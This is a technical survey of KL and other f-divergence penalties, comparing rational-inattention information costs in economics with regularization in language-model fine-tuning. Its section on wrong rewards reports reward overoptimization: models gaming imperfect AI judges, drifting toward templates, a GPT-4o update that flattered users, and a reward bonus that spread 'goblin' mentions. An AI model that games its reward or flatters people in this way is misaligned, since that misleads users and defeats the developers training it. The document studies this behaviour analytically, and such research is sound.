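# Alternatives to Shannon and KL: information costs in economics and f-divergence penalties in language-model fine-tuning

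## Background: KL penalties, mutual information and reward overoptimization

Economists describe people with limited attention by using an information cost, which penalizes learning about one's options before choosing among them. Developers use a divergence penalty when they fine-tune a language model, adjusting the trained model so that people prefer its responses. This penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. The standard information cost is mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, and the standard divergence penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Both lead to the same exponential formula for behaviour, and researchers in both fields now study replacements.

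### The common problem

Suppose a decision maker gives a probability p(a) to each action a on a finite list. Action a brings a payoff r(a), and departures from a reference distribution q cost something. The decision maker maximizes

Σ p(a) r(a) − κ D(p‖q),

where D measures how far p lies from q and κ (kappa) is the price per unit of distance. A higher price keeps p closer to q. The usual choice of D is

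D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) ),

the average, under p, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio t = p/q. The order of the two distributions matters. Here the chosen one comes first, a direction that machine-learning papers often call "reverse KL".

The solution takes one step of calculus. A little more probability on action a brings r(a) and costs κ(log t(a) + 1). At the optimum this net gain is equal across actions, since otherwise it would pay to shift probability from one to another. So log t(a) equals r(a)/κ minus a constant, and

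p(a) = q(a) exp(r(a)/κ) / Z,

where Z, the sum of q(b) exp(r(b)/κ) over all actions b, makes the probabilities add to one. This is the softmax rule with the reference probabilities as weights. If one action pays κ more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, over their odds in the reference. Putting the solution back into the objective gives its highest attainable value, κ log Z.

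### Fine-tuning a language model

In fine-tuning, the action is a response a to a prompt x, and q(a|x) is the probability of that response under a fixed reference model, usually one that developers have already trained on example answers. The payoff has to come from somewhere, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, set out the standard source. Developers draw pairs of responses from the reference model and collect a judgment on which of the two is better. They assume that the judgments follow the Bradley–Terry formula:

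P(a beats b | x) = exp(r(x,a)) / ( exp(r(x,a)) + exp(r(x,b)) ).

The probability that response a wins depends only on the difference in reward between the two responses. If its reward is higher by 1, response a wins 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 percent. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the overall level of the reward for a prompt, but this does no harm, because a constant added to every response's reward cancels in the softmax.

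Developers then fit a reward model, typically a neural network, by choosing the reward function under which the observed judgments are most likely. Next, they tune the language model to maximize average reward minus κ times the KL divergence from the reference, averaged over prompts. (The fine-tuning papers write β for κ.) For each prompt, the ideal response probabilities follow the formula above, which multiplies the reference probability by exp(reward/κ) and normalizes. Developers can't compute the normalizer for a real language model because it sums over every possible response, so they approach the solution by gradient steps or by reweighting samples. Direct preference optimization, discussed later, solves this formula for the reward and so doesn't need a separate reward model.

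### Paying for attention

In the economic version, a person is uncertain about the state of the world θ, holds a prior belief μ(θ), and receives a payoff u(a,θ) from action a. Before acting, the person can run an experiment, which is a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state. Christopher Sims proposed basing the cost of an experiment on its mutual information, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the person's beliefs. Entropy, −Σ μ(θ) log μ(θ), measures uncertainty and is zero when the person knows the state and largest when all states seem equally likely. If the person learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed fee each, the cost is roughly proportional to the expected number of questions.

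Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, solved this problem for a finite list of actions. They first showed that signals can drop out of the analysis. Paying to tell two signals apart is a waste if both lead to the same action, so the best experiment sends at most one signal per action, and one can work directly with p(a|θ), the probability of taking action a in state θ. Write p̄(a) for the average of these probabilities over the prior, which is how often the person takes action a overall. The mutual information is then the prior-average of D_KL(p(·|θ)‖p̄), and the optimal behaviour is

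p(a|θ) = p̄(a) exp(u(a,θ)/κ) / Σ p̄(b) exp(u(b,θ)/κ).

Economists call this the modified logit rule. It matches the fine-tuning formula term by term, with states in place of prompts and payoffs in place of rewards. But the reference in fine-tuning is a frozen model that someone else trained, whereas in the attention problem it is the person's own average behaviour, which is the same in every state and is itself part of what the person chooses. Matějka and McKay reformulate the problem as choosing q to maximize the prior-average of κ log Z.

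A simplified version of their bus-and-train example shows how much this matters. A bus is equally likely to be fast, which pays 1, or slow, which pays 0, and a train always pays R. With a penalty coefficient of 0.5 and R = 0.5, the person takes the bus half the time overall and 73 percent of the time when it is fast. When R rises to 0.6, the person takes the bus 31 percent of the time overall, 50 percent when it is fast and 12 percent when it is slow. Once R passes about 0.72, the person stops checking whether the bus is fast and always takes the train. If the reference were instead fixed at half bus and half train, with the same coefficient, the person would still take the bus 62 percent of the time when it is fast, even at R = 0.75.

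So under mutual information a person may never choose an option, but only because the chosen reference gives it zero probability. *Rational Inattention Lecture 2* (Dean, 2022) gives the test: the average of exp(u(a,θ)/κ) / Σ p̄(b) exp(u(b,θ)/κ) over the prior must equal 1 for every action the person sometimes takes and must not exceed 1 for any other. For the bus at R = 0.75 the average is 0.94, so the person never chooses it. The two problems also differ when the penalty coefficient becomes very large. A language model then stays at its reference and keeps all of the reference's variety, whereas the inattentive person learns nothing and takes whichever action looked best beforehand.

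### Other measures of distance

KL belongs to a large family. For any convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence of p from q is

D_f(p‖q) = Σ q(a) f( p(a)/q(a) ),

the q-average of f at the likelihood ratio. It is never negative, and it is zero when p equals q. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f changes nothing, since the average of t under q is always 1. For this reason many papers write the KL generator simply as t log t. The generators below include such a term where necessary, so that each has its minimum at t = 1. The last two columns give the value of f for an action that has become 10 or 100 times as likely as it was in the reference.

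| Divergence | f(t) | f(10) | f(100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, D_KL(p‖q) | t log t − t + 1 | 14.0 | 361.5 |
| KL in the opposite direction, D_KL(q‖p) | −log t + t − 1 | 6.7 | 94.4 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)²/2 | 40.5 | 4,900.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2)] | 2.1 | 32.2 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 4.7 | 81.0 |
| Total variation | \|t − 1\|/2 | 4.5 | 49.5 |
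| Power family (alpha-divergences) | (t^α − αt + α − 1)/(α(α − 1)) | varies with α | varies with α |

The power family includes several of the other divergences. It gives chi-squared at α = 2, twice the squared Hellinger divergence at α = ½, the KL penalty as α approaches 1, and KL in the opposite direction as α approaches 0. The growth along each row matters more than the level, because the penalty coefficient can absorb any constant factor in f. As the ratio rises from 10 to 100, the KL generator grows 26-fold, chi-squared 121-fold and total variation 11-fold. Raising a response's probability from its reference value of 0.001 to 0.1 adds 0.36 to the KL divergence and 4.9 to the chi-squared divergence.

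Deriving behaviour from a generator f requires its convex conjugate, f∗(s), which is the largest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0. If s is a payoff and f(t) is the cost of reaching the ratio t, then f∗(s) is the best net gain, and its derivative is the ratio that achieves it. For chi-squared, f(t) = (t − 1)²/2. When s = 2, 2t − (t − 1)²/2 is highest at t = 3, where it equals 4, so f∗(2) = 4. For any s, the best ratio is 1 + s, or 0 once s falls below −1. For KL the best ratio is exp(s), which is about 7.4 at s = 2 and stays positive however low s goes. This is where the exponential in the softmax rule comes from, and a different generator replaces it with a different function. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, prove the corresponding result for a broad class of information costs, and they argue that f∗ is more directly related to behaviour than f is.

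### When the reward is wrong

Everything so far takes the payoffs as correct. A reward model is an estimate, and the factor exp(reward/price) magnifies its errors along with its information. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example with three responses. Their reference probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives weight 0.6 to true quality and 0.4 to a spurious score. Let that score be, say, 1 for the rare third response and 0 for the other two, which makes the rewards 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The KL formula then gives:

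| Price κ | Probability of the rare response | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no tuning | 0.02 | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.525 | 0.818 |
| 0.02 | 0.858 | 0.626 | 0.471 |

With a moderate KL penalty, tuning helps, mostly by moving probability from the mediocre second response to the good first one. With a low penalty, the worst response gets most of the probability. This is reward overoptimization, in which true quality falls while the score on an imperfect reward keeps rising.

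Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) documented a clear case of overoptimization in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, to answer medical questions, with a cheap AI judge scoring each answer against a checklist. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge not used in training graded the model's answers to a separate set of hard medical questions. At first both judges' scores rose. Around step 240 the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent and began to fall, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising, to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A judge that was too harsh by a constant amount could not make the scores move in opposite directions, but a judge whose errors changed with the answers could. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined the answers and found them drifting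 toward templates.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in a publicly released model. An update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The results of offline evaluations and small user trials looked good, but the released model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

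Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported the first careful measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked with GPT-3 models and used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized against those. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. When they picked the best of n sampled responses, the gold score followed d(b − cd), with b and c depending on the size of the small reward model. Under reinforcement learning, it followed d(b − c log d). In both cases, the gold score rises and then falls as d grows. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at any given d. It had the same effect as stopping early on the same curve, although they cautioned that this result might be sensitive to training settings.

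Later work has explained the rising part of the curve and related it to the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models true rewards as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a KL budget K, the gain over the reference is at most K/c + cσ²/2 for every positive c, and minimizing over c gives a bound of σ√(2K). The number of comparisons M also limits the gain, so the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL. The paper's experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit this prediction well and clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish much less clearly between √log M and log M, since with the smallest reward model the two fits explain 99.2 and 99.0 percent of the variation,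 respectively.

Keeping the KL divergence small does not guarantee safety from overoptimization, however. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal-reasoning models, accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 0.500 to 0.333 while the logged KL was still below 0.01 and the reward was rising. That drop represents only 14 questions, but by the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 had fallen by 0.43. A more accurate judge does not necessarily train a better model, either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared AI judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, but the others trained better-rated story writers in seven of eight matched settings. Removing the separate reward model also does not help much. Rafailov and colleagues (2024),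 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found similar deterioration in methods without one, often before a single pass through the data was complete.

Still, optimizing an imperfect reward does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a reward that is too high by the same constant everywhere. It ranks responses exactly as the true reward does, so optimizing it does no damage. Errors do damage when they favour responses that optimization can reach, and the choice of divergence affects which responses those are.

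### Three questions about the divergence

When a rare option earns a reward bonus, the increase in its probability grows exponentially with the bonus under a KL penalty and linearly under a chi-squared penalty. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a bonus. A reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs without them in 76.2 percent of the datasets the company audited. Mentions of goblins multiplied across several models, including in conversations that did not use the personality.

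With a fixed reference and a KL penalty, no option's probability falls to zero, however low its reward. Other divergences can set a probability to exactly zero, as the chi-squared conjugate shows. This is useful if the option is harmful, but a problem if its reward is wrongly low.

Tuning can do more harm than good when the errors in the reward are large enough. Huang and colleagues argue that KL is too weak a penalty when preference data cover only some of the possible responses. Whether a stronger penalty helps depends on where the errors fall and how extreme they are.

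## How the divergence determines which actions are chosen

Let the reference distribution q be fixed, and let u(a) be the payoff of action a. The decision maker picks the probabilities p(a) to maximize

Σ p(a) u(a) − κ Σ q(a) f( p(a)/q(a) ),

and the probabilities must add to one. Under a KL penalty the answer is the softmax rule. The same method works for every f-divergence, and only one function in the answer changes.

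### The general rule

Write t(a) for the likelihood ratio p(a)/q(a), and attach a multiplier λ to the condition that the probabilities add to one. The Lagrangian is then

λ + Σ q(a) [ t(a)(u(a) − λ) − κ f(t(a)) ].

For a given λ, each action has a bracket of its own, so the decision maker can pick its ratio without looking at the other actions. Dividing the bracket by κ leaves st − f(t), with s = (u(a) − λ)/κ. The largest value of that expression is the convex conjugate f∗(s), and the ratio that attains it is the derivative of f∗ at s. Hence

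p(a) = q(a) · (f∗)′( (u(a) − λ)/κ ),

where λ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add to one.

Each generator in the earlier table has its minimum at t = 1, so (f∗)′(0) = 1. An action whose payoff equals the multiplier λ therefore keeps its reference probability, while actions with higher payoffs gain probability and actions with lower payoffs lose it. Adding a constant to every payoff raises λ by the same constant and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising λ can only lower the ratios, so bisection can find λ, as *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) points out. For a language model, this search is as impractical as computing the softmax normalizer.

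Bloedel and colleagues prove the rule for attention problems, in which the decision maker also chooses the reference. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) state it for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*. They assume that f′ is undefined at t = 0, which excludes chi-squared, but the rule above also covers chi-squared once its ratio has a floor at zero.

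Under a KL penalty the ratio is exp(s), and solving for the multiplier gives λ = κ log Z. Subtracting λ inside the exponential is the same as dividing by Z outside it, so one can ignore the constraint at first and normalize at the end. This shortcut fails for other divergences. For example, suppose two equally likely actions have payoffs of 2 and 0, with a chi-squared penalty and κ = 1. Ignoring the constraint gives ratios of 3 and 1, which normalize to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, but the true optimum is 1 and 0. If both payoffs rise by 10, the shortcut gives 0.54 and 0.46, while the optimum does not change. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) therefore treats normalizing at the end as a separate proposal, although earlier work had presented it as the solution.

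Softmax also makes the odds between two actions depend only on their own payoffs and reference probabilities, regardless of what other actions are available. With other divergences, a third action can change those odds by changing λ. For example, suppose two actions have payoffs 1 and 0, equal reference probabilities, and a weight of 1 on the divergence. Chi-squared gives them probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. If we add a third action with payoff 2 and set each reference probability to one third, the new action gets probability two thirds, the action with payoff 1 gets one third, and the action with payoff 0 gets zero. Under KL, the odds between the original two actions are e to 1 in both cases.

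The next table gives the ratio for each divergence and the slope of f at its two ends, which the following parts rely on. It uses the same generators as the earlier table.

| Divergence | Likelihood ratio at s = (u − λ)/κ | f′ as t falls to 0 | f′ as t grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | exp(s) | −∞ | ∞ |
| Chi-squared | 1 + s, or 0 if s < −1 | −1 | ∞ |
| Mixed chi-squared | W(exp(1 + s)) | −∞ | ∞ |
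| Jensen–Shannon | exp(2s)/(2 − exp(2s)) | −∞ | ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1/(1 − s)² | −∞ | 1 |
| KL in the opposite direction | 1/(1 − s) | −∞ | 1 |
| Power family, α > 1 | (1 + (α − 1)s)^(1/(α − 1)), or 0 if the base is negative | −1/(α − 1) | ∞ |
| Power family, α < 1 | (1 + (α − 1)s)^(1/(α − 1)) | −∞ | 1/(1 − α) |

The W in the mixed row is the Lambert function, where W(y) is the number x for which x·exp(x) = y. It appears because the mixed generator is the sum of the chi-squared and KL generators, so its slope is t − 1 + log t. Setting this slope equal to s and exponentiating gives t·exp(t) = exp(1 + s). When s is large, the t in the slope outweighs the logarithm and the ratio grows almost linearly. When s is very negative, the logarithm dominates and the ratio shrinks exponentially, as under KL. Huang and colleagues use this to show that if rewards range from 0 to R, the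 mixed ratio lies between roughly exp(−R/κ) and 1 + R/κ, whereas the KL ratio can reach about exp(R/κ).

The power-family formula is the q-exponential, which the physicist Constantino Tsallis introduced in statistical mechanics. The q in the name is an index, equal to 2 − α here, and is unrelated to the reference distribution. The q-exponential becomes the ordinary exponential as α approaches 1. *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (Ui, 2026) derives the rule for the whole family but numbers its members differently, with chi-squared at −3, KL at −1 and squared Hellinger at 0.

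### Where the divergences agree

For small changes, the choice among smooth divergences hardly matters. Near t = 1 both f and its slope are zero, so f(t) is close to f″(1)(t − 1)²/2, which is the chi-squared generator times a constant. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) uses this expansion to study the worst case over distributions close to a reference. Applied to the choice rule, it gives

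p(a) ≈ q(a) [ 1 + (u(a) − ū)/(κ f″(1)) ],

where ū is the average payoff under the reference. The divergence enters only through f″(1), and a change in the price can offset that.

Comparing two divergences at the same κ can mislead because their scales may differ. As scaled in the tables, f″(1) is 1 for KL, chi-squared and the whole power family, but ½ for squared Hellinger, ¼ for Jensen–Shannon and 2 for the mixed penalty. At equal κ, Jensen–Shannon therefore penalizes small changes a quarter as strongly as KL, and the mixed penalty does so twice as strongly. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026), which builds training losses from f-divergences, requires f″(1) = 1 to put them all on one scale. Wu and colleagues also omit the factor of one half from both chi-squared and Jensen–Shannon, so a penalty weight of κ in their formulas corresponds to 2κ here.

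With f″(1) = 1 throughout, an action whose payoff exceeds λ by 0.1κ has a ratio of 1.100 under chi-squared, 1.105 under KL, 1.108 under Jensen–Shannon and 1.111 under KL in the opposite direction. If the payoff exceeds λ by κ, the first three ratios are 2, 2.7 and 4.7, and the fourth has no finite value. The divergences therefore give very different ratios once payoff differences are about as large as κ.

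Total variation is an exception, because its generator has a kink at t = 1. Moving a unit of probability from one action to another adds κ to the penalty, regardless of how much has already moved. An action therefore keeps its reference probability if the best action's payoff is less than κ higher, and its probability falls to zero if the gap is larger than κ.

### When a poor action disappears

Whether a poor action can end up with probability zero depends on the slope of f at t = 0. Giving a dropped action a small probability again lowers the payoff but also reduces the divergence. Under KL, the slope at zero is minus infinity, so the divergence initially falls at an infinite rate, which outweighs any finite loss of payoff. *Extreme points of sets of probability measures and φ-divergences* (2026) proves more generally that mixing in a little of any distribution that covers the missing actions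 initially lowers the divergence at an infinite rate. This holds for KL, Jensen–Shannon, squared Hellinger and the power family with α between 0 and 1, but not for chi-squared.

Under chi-squared the sliver saves at most κ per unit of probability, so every action that pays less than λ − κ gets nothing. Call this cutoff θ. The rule then takes a simple form,

p(a) = q(a) (u(a) − θ)/κ for actions that pay more than θ, and 0 for the rest,

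and θ is the number at which the q-average of max(u − θ, 0) equals κ. As long as every action survives, λ is just the reference-average payoff. The first action therefore disappears when it pays κ less than that average. As the price falls, the cutoff rises and actions disappear one at a time, starting with the worst.

Suppose two actions start out equally likely, and the better one's payoff is higher by w. The ratios must add to 2, and the slopes of f at the two ratios must differ by w/κ. Under chi-squared the worse action has probability ½ − w/(4κ), which reaches zero at w = 2κ. Under KL it has probability 1/(1 + exp(w/κ)), which is still 0.12 at w = 2κ. At w = κ the two probabilities are close, 0.25 under chi-squared and 0.27 under KL.

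Other members of the power family with α above 1 also give the worse action zero probability once the gap reaches 2^(α−1)/(α − 1) times κ. This threshold is 2.8κ for α = 1.5 and 10.7κ for α = 1.1, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. Ui shows that below α = 1, the worse action's probability shrinks only as a power of the gap, (w/κ)^(−1/(1−α)), instead of exponentially. When w = 10κ, that probability is about 0.00005 under KL but almost 0.05 under KL in the opposite direction.

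The mixed penalty gives every action a positive probability because its KL part, at any positive weight, restores the infinite slope at zero. Huang and colleagues add the KL part because their training loss requires every response to have a positive probability.

Research on robust planning classifies divergences differently, in a setting where the divergence is limited rather than penalized. In *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, Love and Bayraksan consider a planner who guards against the distribution with the highest expected cost within a given divergence of the reference. They count KL among the divergences that can "suppress" a scenario, or reduce its probability to zero. A distribution that puts all its probability on one scenario has a finite KL divergence from the reference, equal to the logarithm of one over that scenario's reference probability. If the limit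 is large enough to allow this for the costliest scenario, it no longer binds, the implied penalty weight drops to zero, and all the other scenarios are suppressed at once. Under chi-squared, scenarios are suppressed one by one as the limit grows. When KL is penalized with a fixed positive weight instead of limited, it suppresses no scenarios.

### How far a rare action can rise

When an action is already more likely than under the reference distribution, f′ is the marginal penalty for raising its probability further. Suppose one action has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 10, all other actions have a reward of 0, and the penalty coefficient is 1.

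Under the chi-squared penalty, λ is the reference average, which is almost zero. The rare action's ratio is therefore 1 + 10 = 11, and its probability rises to 0.000011. Under the KL penalty, the ratio before normalizing is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the probability rises to 0.022.

Jensen–Shannon leads to a very different result because its marginal penalty for promoting an action levels off. The denominator 2 − exp(2s) reaches zero at s = 0.35, so no action's payoff can exceed λ by more than 0.35. The rare action's payoff is 10, so λ must be at least 9.65, far above the payoffs of the ordinary actions. Together, the ordinary actions get about two billionths of the probability, and the rare action gets the rest. Part of this comes from Jensen–Shannon's small f″(1), but rescaling the divergence so that f″(1) = 1 changes little. A payoff can then exceed λ by at most 2 log 2, or 1.39, and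 the rare action still gets 0.993 of the probability.

The next table repeats the calculation for the other divergences, all with f″(1) = 1 and a penalty coefficient of 1. The third column gives the reward at which the rare action would have probability one half. The last column uses the earlier example of two equally likely actions, with a gap of 2.

| Divergence | Rare action's probability at reward 10 | Reward needed for probability ½ | Worse of two equal actions, gap 2 |
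|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.000011 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Mixed chi-squared | 0.000018 | 250,000 | 0.09 |
| KL penalty | 0.022 | 13.8 | 0.12 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.993 | 2.2 | 0.15 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.960 | 2.8 | 0.16 |
| KL in the opposite direction | 0.900 | 2.0 | 0.19 |

The required reward grows in proportion to 1/q under chi-squared and to log(1/q) under KL. For the last three divergences it hardly depends on q, so an action whose reward passes a fixed level becomes likely however rare it is under the reference. If the rare action had a reference probability of one in a billion, its probability at reward 10 would fall to 0.00002 under KL but would still be 0.993 under Jensen–Shannon.

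The change around that level is abrupt. The original action has a reference probability of one in a million. Under the rescaled Jensen–Shannon penalty, a reward of 1 raises its probability to about five in a million, and a reward of 1.5 raises it to 10 percent. A reward model that overrates a rare response by slightly more than the penalty coefficient could therefore do a lot of damage.

An unlimited slope does not guarantee safety either, because the slope may rise very slowly. Bloedel and colleagues include a "double exponential" divergence with conjugate exp(exp(s) − 1) − 1. Its slope has no upper limit, but after rescaling it reaches only about 5 at a ratio of one million, compared with 13.8 for KL. With this divergence, the rare action in the example gets a probability of about 0.97.

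How one combines two divergences also matters. Adding the generators, as the mixed penalty does, applies both penalties in full, so the chi-squared part keeps an action's ratio growing almost linearly with its payoff. Bloedel and colleagues instead average the two conjugates, which averages the ratios. Every action still keeps some probability, but the ratio again grows exponentially at high payoffs. With only 1 percent of the weight on KL, the rare action's ratio at reward 10 is about 230 and its probability is 0.0002, about twenty times the probability under chi-squared alone.

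### Actions outside the reference

If q(a) = 0, the ratio p(a)/q(a) is undefined, so the divergence needs an extra rule. The standard rule, which *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) includes in its definition, takes the limit as q(a) shrinks to zero. Each unit of probability on actions with zero reference probability then adds κ times the limiting slope of f to the penalty. For KL and chi-squared that slope is infinite, so these actions are never chosen, however high their reward.

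Where the slope levels off, the cost per unit is finite, and such an action can enter. It enters if its payoff minus that cost exceeds the λ computed from the reference actions alone. Love and Bayraksan call this "popping" and show that only the best outside action can enter, because all outside actions have the same cost per unit and probability therefore moves to the one with the highest payoff.

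The result can look odd, because an action can get no probability while one with a lower payoff gets some. In an example from Ui, three actions have payoffs 2, 1 and 0, the price is 1, and the reference puts all its probability on the action with payoff 0. The divergence is the power family at α = −1, whose slope levels off at ½. The action with payoff 2 gets positive probability, so λ = 2 − ½ = 1.5. The ratio of the reference action's new probability to its reference probability is then (1 + 2 × 1.5)^(−½) = ½. So the actions with payoffs 2 and 0 each get probability ½, and the action with payoff 1 gets none.

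Researchers often rule out choosing actions to which the reference gives zero probability. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that studies in that field commonly admit only distributions within the reference's support, even where the divergence would allow others. In fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues assume that the reference gives every response a positive probability. Under a divergence that levels off, though, a tiny positive reference probability leads to almost the same outcome as zero, as the rare-action example shows.

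### Chi-squared compared with KL

Chi-squared penalizes promoting rare actions more than KL does, and penalizes eliminating common ones less. Love and Bayraksan show both effects in a numerical example, a plan for building power plants with six equally likely cost scenarios. They set the budgets so that the two divergences agree on small changes. In the worst case under KL, the costliest scenario has a probability of 0.72 and the three cheapest have between 0.005 and 0.011 each. Under chi-squared, the costliest has 0.64 and the three cheapest have exactly zero. The difference for the costliest scenario is small because no scenario starts out rare. Each starts at 1/6, so its probability can grow at most sixfold.

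The gap between KL and chi-squared is wider when some options are rare. In the earlier three-response example, a spurious bonus favours the rare worst response. With a penalty weight of 0.02, that response's probability rises to 0.858 under KL but only 0.135 under chi-squared. Under chi-squared, the mediocre common response is never chosen and the good one gets the remaining 0.865, so true quality is 0.832, compared with 0.471 under KL. With a weight of 0.1, true quality is 0.862 under chi-squared and 0.818 under KL.

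The error in this example favours chi-squared because it inflates the reward of a rare response. Suppose the reward model also misranks the two common responses, scoring the good one at 0.36 and the mediocre one at 0.54. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the good response has a probability of 0.13 under KL and 0.03 under chi-squared, so true quality is 0.62 under KL and 0.60 under chi-squared. If the weight drops to 0.09, chi-squared gives the good response zero probability.

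## Posterior-separable information costs

Economists usually define the cost of an experiment in terms of the beliefs its signals produce. This lets them replace Shannon's entropy with other measures of uncertainty and still solve the problem with the same simple method.

### A price for each belief

Suppose a signal leaves the person with belief γ, which gives state θ the probability γ(θ), and let Q(γ) be the probability that the experiment leads to this belief. Such a belief is a "posterior", as opposed to the prior μ. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call a cost posterior-separable if it has the form

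κ [ Σ Q(γ) T(γ) − T(μ) ],

where T is a strictly convex function. Posteriors must average to the prior, so the convexity of T makes all learning costly, and subtracting T(μ) makes learning nothing free. One can read −T as a measure of uncertainty and the cost as its expected fall. Each posterior has its own price, which doesn't depend on what other posteriors the experiment might have produced.

T may change with the prior. If the same T applies at every prior, the cost is uniformly posterior-separable. Shannon's cost is of this kind, with T(γ) = Σ γ(θ) log γ(θ), the negative of entropy.

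For example, take two equally likely states and an experiment that raises the probability of state one to 0.8 a quarter of the time and lowers it to 0.4 otherwise. The average posterior must equal the prior, and here both are 0.5. The Shannon cost is 0.063κ. If the person takes action a only after the favourable signal, an observer will see action a 40 percent of the time in state one and 10 percent of the time in state two. Action a occurs a quarter of the time overall, so the observer can use Bayes' rule to recover the belief behind it, 0.5 × 0.4/0.25 = 0.8. Economists can therefore test these models using only data on choices.

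### Finding the best posteriors

For each action, define the net payoff at belief γ as the expected payoff minus the price of the belief,

N(a,γ) = Σ γ(θ) u(a,θ) − κ T(γ).

The person wants the highest average net payoff, subject only to the posteriors averaging to the prior. With two states, one can solve this with a graph of each action's net payoff against the probability of state one. Each curve is a straight line minus a convex function, so it is concave. If a chord joins a point on one curve to a point on another, its height at the prior is the average net payoff from using those two posteriors. The best experiment corresponds to the chord that is highest there. Economists call the method concavification because the highest chords, together with parts of the original curves, form the lowest concave function that lies on or above all the curves.

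The first-order condition for an optimum is that a single straight line touches the curves at the chosen posteriors and lies on or above them everywhere else. With more than two states, the line becomes a hyperplane, whose slopes are the Lagrange multipliers on the constraint that posteriors average to the prior.

Suppose a person must say which of two equally likely states holds, and earns w for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. By symmetry the touching line is flat, so the person raises p, the probability of being right, until w = κT′(p), with T written as a function of p. Under Shannon's cost, T′(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), so p = 1/(1 + exp(−w/κ)), which is about 0.73 when w = κ.

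With any number of states and actions, the Shannon condition is that, for each state θ, the ratio γ(θ)/exp(u(a,θ)/κ) is the same for every action a the person sometimes takes, where γ is the posterior that leads them to take a. Combining this condition with Bayes' rule gives the modified logit rule of Matějka and McKay.

In the same picture, if w = κ, the best posteriors are 0.27 and 0.73, and they remain the best for any prior between them because the touching line stays where it is. At a prior of 0.7, for example, the person still moves to one of these two posteriors, but reaches 0.73 in 93 percent of cases. At a prior above 0.73, the person learns nothing. Caplin and colleagues show that this invariance of the best posteriors is essentially what separates the uniform class from the wider one.

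The method also limits how many actions a person needs. When the line touches more than two curves, one can still write the prior as an average of just two of the touching points. With n states, n points are enough. Caplin and colleagues prove this by splitting any optimal strategy into optimal strategies with linearly independent posteriors, so each uses at most n posteriors. A manager who is unsure only whether demand will be high or low never needs more than two production levels, even with a hundred to choose from. Ties can bring in others, but those don't raise the manager's payoff.

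### The price of certainty

T also determines whether anyone will choose to become certain. Tsallis's entropies are a family of alternatives to Shannon's, with T(γ) = (Σ γ(θ)^σ − 1)/(σ − 1). The cost is quadratic when σ = 2 and approaches Shannon's cost as σ approaches 1.

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2023), in *The Cost of Information*, proposed another cost. If P_i is the distribution of signals in state i, the log-likelihood-ratio cost is

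Σ β_ij D_KL(P_i‖P_j),

summed over all ordered pairs of different states. The coefficient β_ij is the price of evidence against state j when state i is true. For a fixed prior this cost is posterior-separable, but its T changes with the prior, so it lies outside the uniform class.

The next table gives the cost of being right with probability p in the case of two equally likely states. The log-likelihood-ratio cost in this case is proportional to (2p − 1) log(p/(1 − p)), with coefficients set so that all three costs agree when p is close to 1/2. The marginal cost at each p equals the reward w at which a person would choose that accuracy. All figures are multiples of κ.

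| Accuracy p | Shannon: total | Shannon: marginal | Quadratic: total | Quadratic: marginal | Log-likelihood ratio: total | Log-likelihood ratio: marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.131 | 1.10 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.137 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 2.20 | 0.320 | 1.60 | 0.439 | 3.32 |
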